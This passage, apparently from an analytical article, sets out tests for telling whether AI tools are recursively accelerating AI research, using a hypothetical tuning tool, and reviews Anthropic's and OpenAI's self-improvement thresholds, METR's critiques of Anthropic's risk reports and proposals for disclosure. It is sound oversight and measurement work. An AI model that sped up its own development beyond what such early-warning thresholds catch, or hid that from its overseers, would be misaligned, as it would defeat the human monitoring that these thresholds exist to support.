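Next, two teams get 1,000 processors each for three months. Only one team uses Tuner, and Tuner's own computation comes out of that team's share. Both teams then train a final model with equal compute. Compared with the company's old recipe, the compute multiplier is 1.2 for the team without Tuner and 1.5 for the team with it. Tuner passes the second test too, because its team used the same compute to find a recipe 1.25 times as efficient as the other team's.

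The company uses the better recipe to build its next model, which scores higher on nearly every benchmark. It then runs two versions of Tuner, one powered by the old model and one by the new. Each version post-trains the same small base model five times on the same budget. The base model scores 30 before training, and averages 48.1 after training by the old version and 48.4 after training by the new one. Repeated runs typically differ from their average by about one point.

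The difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.8, so the new version could be better by at most about a tenth of the old version's 18-point gain. Perhaps Tuner's value came from running overnight and restarting failed jobs immediately, which the old model could already do. The new model has more knowledge but doesn't choose better experiments.

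Suppose that Tuner keeps delivering a multiplier of 1.5 every three months and that ideas don't get harder to find. The table compares its yearly effect on software efficiency with that of a tool whose multiplier also starts at 1.5 but rises by 0.1 every three months:

| Tool | Growth in first year | Growth in second year |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.2 every three months) | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Tuner (1.5 every three months) | 5.1 times | 5.1 times |
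| Improving tool (1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and so on) | 7.3 times | 17.6 times |

After one year, an outsider would see rapid progress in both cases and might well call both recursive. The successor test could distinguish them as soon as the first new model was ready.

### Waiting for the one-off gains to end

The last test requires a long wait more than a large budget. When progress speeds up, the company lists the possible one-off causes, such as a backlog of untested ideas, waste in old code, a burst of hiring or a new kind of training. It estimates in advance when the effect of each should run out, then keeps measuring progress after those dates.

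The wait is necessary because a one-off gain can look like a faster trend. If a single improvement is worth a year of normal progress and arrives gradually over twelve months, the pace doubles for that year and then returns to normal. Anthropic's faster period, as METR measured it, had lasted about a year. The fall in OpenAI's loss may also reflect a programme catching up after two slow years.

The two possibilities can be told apart fairly quickly once the one-off gain ends. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the old pace was about 15 points a year and the new one is about 29. After half a year, a model on the faster pace would be about 7 points ahead, the same as the gap between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. But a company may release only one or two leading models in that time, so a single unusually good or bad one could distort the comparison.

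Growth that stays at 29 points would rule out a single temporary gain, but a loop below its threshold can also keep growth at a higher level. Growth that keeps rising would be stronger evidence of recursive acceleration, though a series of separate chance discoveries could produce the same curve for a while. A shortage of processors or a deliberate slowdown could hide a working loop.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

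AI companies have set their own thresholds for when faster research should trigger extra precautions. Anthropic's safety policy, effective from July 2026, has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

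The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

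OpenAI's High level is about labour uplift, the first link in the chain. Anthropic's threshold and the speed condition in OpenAI's Critical level are about the pace of progress, the second link. OpenAI requires a fivefold speedup and Anthropic a doubling, so a company could be far past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. Neither pace condition requires the speedup to keep growing, so a powerful tool that never improved could meet both, at least until ideas became harder to find. The thresholds are sensible warnings, since fast progress can be dangerous whatever drives it, but crossing one doesn't prove recursion.

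In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic progressed slowly for part of that time, so the speedup by the policy's measure could be less than twofold.

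Anthropic was unsure in the summer whether the speedup exceeded a factor of two. Its public risk report in August put the speedup below two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar view of the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. That is a long delay for an early warning, because a company moving at twice its old pace would make more than seven months' worth of normal progress in that time.

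METR had found a more basic problem in its review of Anthropic's February report, where the company had counted one missing survey answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The August report did estimate the speedup, so the threshold is now closer to measuring the right thing, but outsiders still can't check the estimate.

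### What developers should disclose

CSET's workshop concluded that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting three kinds of indicators more systematically: measures of general AI capability, benchmarks for AI research skills, and signs of how far automation has progressed inside companies. They note that recent transparency laws don't focus on these indicators, and that governments have several ways to make them more visible.

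They also warn that more data may not settle the dispute, because experts who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau have different assumptions about how research works. For example, a rise in the share of AI-written code fits both views. The six tests are more useful because the two sides can agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

The UK's AISI wrote its primer partly to set out what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. It is concerned that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort, not mandate requirements.

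METR would like AI companies to survey managers or people who study productivity, instead of relying on each employee's view of their own work, and to ask about value as well as speed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it has withheld.

Anthropic redacted details that it said could help competitors, but that reason applies to some results more than others. A description of a new training method would help a competitor directly. The ratio between two trained models' scores in a successor test would reveal much less, though competitors could still learn from it how well the company's agents work.

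For now, outsiders can run parts of several tests:

| Test | What public data allow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool at random | METR's trials with developers and its fixed research task | A trial inside a frontier company |
| Hold compute fixed | Contests on small models with set budgets | Training and experiment compute for frontier models |
| Repeat gains at larger scale | Repeating published changes to small models at 10 and 100 times the compute | Results near frontier size |
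| Record human decisions | Partial accounts, such as Cai and colleagues' record of their pretraining run | A full log of a frontier training cycle |
| Successor test | Comparing released models on the same small training job | Two versions of a new model, made with and without the tool |
| Outlast one-off gains | Capability scores and a few loss records | Compute figures, unreleased models and more time |

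The scale test is the easiest to extend, because Karpathy's code is public and anyone with a modest budget can try to repeat its gains in larger models. The missing half of the successor test is the hardest to get, because only a company that trains strong models can make both versions. It would have to make one without its best tools and accept that this version might be worse.
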